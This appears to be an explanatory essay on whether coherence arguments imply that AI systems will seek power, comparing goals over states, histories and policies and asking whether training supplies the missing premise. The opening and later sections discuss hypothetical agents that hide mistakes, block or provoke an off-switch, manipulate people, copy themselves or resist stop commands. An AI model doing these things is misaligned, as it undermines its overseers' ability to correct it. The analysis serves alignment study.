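If the owner might press the button on any given day, a history-based goal can reward the robot for stopping whenever the owner presses it. But the robot's score then depends partly on how often that happens. If stopping earns less than a full day's work, the robot scores higher when the owner doesn't press the button, so it has a reason to hide its mistakes or block the owner from pressing it. If stopping earns more, the robot has a reason to provoke the owner into pressing it.

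Turner relayed another suggestion: give a score of 0 to any history in which the agent disables the means of correcting it, and otherwise reward the final state. Turner thought this mostly worked for the simple case but found it "hacky". It bans one bad action without accounting for what would happen if people stepped in. It also gives the agent no reason to seek correction, and manipulating people can still score as well as any other option.

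Utility functions over policies don't have these limits, but they include far too much, as the participant recognised. If every policy gets an independent random utility, each is equally likely to be the best, which gives the same result as counting policies equally. Adding observations to the goal doesn't help, because an agent's policy and observations together determine its actions, so these goals can depend on actions too.

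The participant also noted that we can turn any state-based goal into a goal over policies by scoring each policy on the states it leads to. The class of goals over policies therefore contains the goals that produce instrumental convergence along with all those that don't. The participant hoped to find a smaller class that could express "humans keep control" but not a preference for one arbitrary policy over another, and didn't know how to define it. Such a class would merge policies that act the same way in a few important situations, such as when someone reaches for the switch, and ignore most other differences.

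### The premise that outcomes matter

Shah thinks anyone who expects an AI's goals to be about states needs to argue for it. They can't argue from consistency alone, since Shah's construction gives every policy a utility function over histories. Shah later added that if AI would be dangerous in our world, it should also be dangerous in a perfectly predictable one. In that world the AI has no use for probabilities, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than that its preferences aren't circular, so it would be strange if human extinction followed from them.

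One reply was that nothing is missing, because any argument about consistency already specifies what the agent is consistent about. Shah answered that this specification is the missing premise. To derive instrumental convergence from consistent preferences over states, we first need some reason to think the AI will have preferences over states. Shah thought there were such reasons, including that people will want systems that achieve goals, and objected only to presenting the conclusion as a theorem. Shah later came to think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, because deep reinforcement learning had turned out to be more promising than expected.

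In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues against Shah and calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A commenter on Shah's post had suggested that consistency could matter without being decisive, because the goal-directed part of a partly goal-directed AI will tend to remove the rest. Shah found this plausible but thought that a proof would need some assumption about what the rest of the system is like. The goal-directed part would also need to favour outcomes of some particular kind. If it favours one exact series of twitches, removing everything that interferes with the twitching makes the AI twitch more reliably.

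Another commenter found the post useful because many people confuse states with histories in these arguments. The commenter thought that states are too restrictive and histories too flexible for most of the arguments people want to make. In the warehouse, goals about the shelves at closing time can't express "fill the orders in the sequence in which they arrived", while goals over action-observation histories also include hating left turns. The owner could make the order sequence part of the state by keeping a ledger of completed orders, but a detailed enough ledger would make goals over states too flexible as well.

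Another commenter proposed a rule for goals that lie between the two. An agent could care about history, but if it prefers an hour in situation A to an hour in situation B, it shouldn't prefer two hours in B to two hours in A. The simplest goals that obey this rule give each observation a fixed number of points per step. If the numbers are random, 90 per cent of these goals favour staying on for all fifty steps of the example world, because "off" gets the most points only a tenth of the time. Without the rule, a goal could give an unrelated number to every possible tally of the steps spent on each observation. Such goals ignore the order of events, so many histories in which the agent stays on count as one, and only 15 per cent of the goals favour staying on to the end. The rule makes a large difference here, but it is another assumption about what agents care about.

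### Whether training supplies the premise

Years after Shah's post, a critic argued that it missed the point of the original argument. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement, we can sell them a cherry for their apple, a banana for the cherry and an apple for the banana. They end up with an apple again, but three pennies poorer. Shah's construction offers a defence, because they might value the history of trading in a circle for its own sake. The critic replied that reinforcement learning would eliminate such preferences, because most training environments grade later outcomes and an agent that goes round in circles scores worse. The critic thought that evolution does the same, and that this is why animals mostly behave as though they rank the things they want.

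Philosophers have discussed the same defence for people, under the name *fine individuation*. If an apple obtained at noon and an apple obtained an hour later count as different outcomes, nobody's choices can show that their preferences are circular. One proposed remedy is to ask people whether they regarded the two apples as different. The critic's answer doesn't rely on asking, because training acts on behaviour and the agent loses the pennies whether or not it enjoys losing them.

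Another commenter replied that this supports Shah's argument by filling the gap in it. The first part of the case for danger is that the agent cares about outcomes, which needs a reason. The second is that a highly competent agent will pursue power if it cares about outcomes. "Because training grades outcomes" is a good reason for the first part, and the commenter noted that companies already train models this way when they reward answers that a program can check. The commenter strongly expected future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter thought the possibility of something else was important for making AI safe.

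This reply is logically correct. The critic is also right about preferences that reduce the agent's reward, but many preferences over histories don't. If a grader in the fifty-step world checks only whether the final observation is a 7, then 9⁴⁹ action sequences earn full marks. An agent that prefers to take action 3 before every 5 can do so and still get a perfect score, so grading doesn't train the preference away. Graders can also assess how the agent works. If one deducts points whenever a model fails to ask permission, training rewards a preference over histories. The model might learn to value asking for its own sake, or to ask only as a means to points.

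Training on outcomes therefore also merges some policies into groups, since it can't distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. But these groups depend on what the grader checks and which situations come up, so they may not match the groups that a theorem about states assumes.

### Where the choice of goal space goes

We can count policies without specifying what their goals are about, but the result still depends on how we weight the policies. Equal weights give the same result as counting goals over action-observation histories equally, which is one of the most permissive choices available. To get the result for goals over final observations, we have to give a series of actions that ends on a 7 about 1,700 times the weight of a series that ends on "off". Anyone who defends those weights has to explain why the many ways of ending up switched off should count as one, which is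 the same question we face when choosing what goals are about.

The other weightings bring in the choice at different points. If we keep only the policies that succeed at a task, we have to choose what the task is about, such as the last observation or the whole run. A simplicity weighting depends on which descriptions are short in the chosen programming language. Weighting each policy by the probability that training produces it is better, because that probability is a fact about the training process rather than something we choose. It would still depend on the particular training tasks and graders, but researchers could estimate it without first deciding what the resulting goals are about.

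Even with the right weights, we have to say which policies seek power, and we can't judge that by how many outcomes a policy keeps within reach unless we have a list of outcomes. If outcomes include idle commands, an agent that switches itself off at the first step still has 10⁴⁹ outcomes within reach, as many as one that starts with action 7, so switching off loses it no options. The policy counts in the fifty-step world avoid this problem only because they use a fixed test of whether the agent is still on. For the real world, someone would have to choose similar tests, such as whether an AI copies itself to another computer or resists a command to stop.

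Counting policies turns claims about goal spaces into claims about behavior, which we can test. If an agent's goal depends only on the final screen, differences in the log shouldn't affect its choices. We could offer it two routes that lead to the same final screen but leave different logs, and charge a small fee for one of them. An agent that cares only about the screen and the fee always takes the free route. If it regularly pays to leave a particular log, its goal includes more than the screen. Because the test uses the agent's choices, we don't have to trust what it says about its goal.

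A test like this covers only the situations we try. Most people would expect an agent that has taken the free route a thousand times to take it again, which assumes that policies that treat similar situations alike have more weight than policies that don't. If every policy had equal weight, the thousand results would be no evidence about the next choice, and the agent would be as likely to pay the fee as not.
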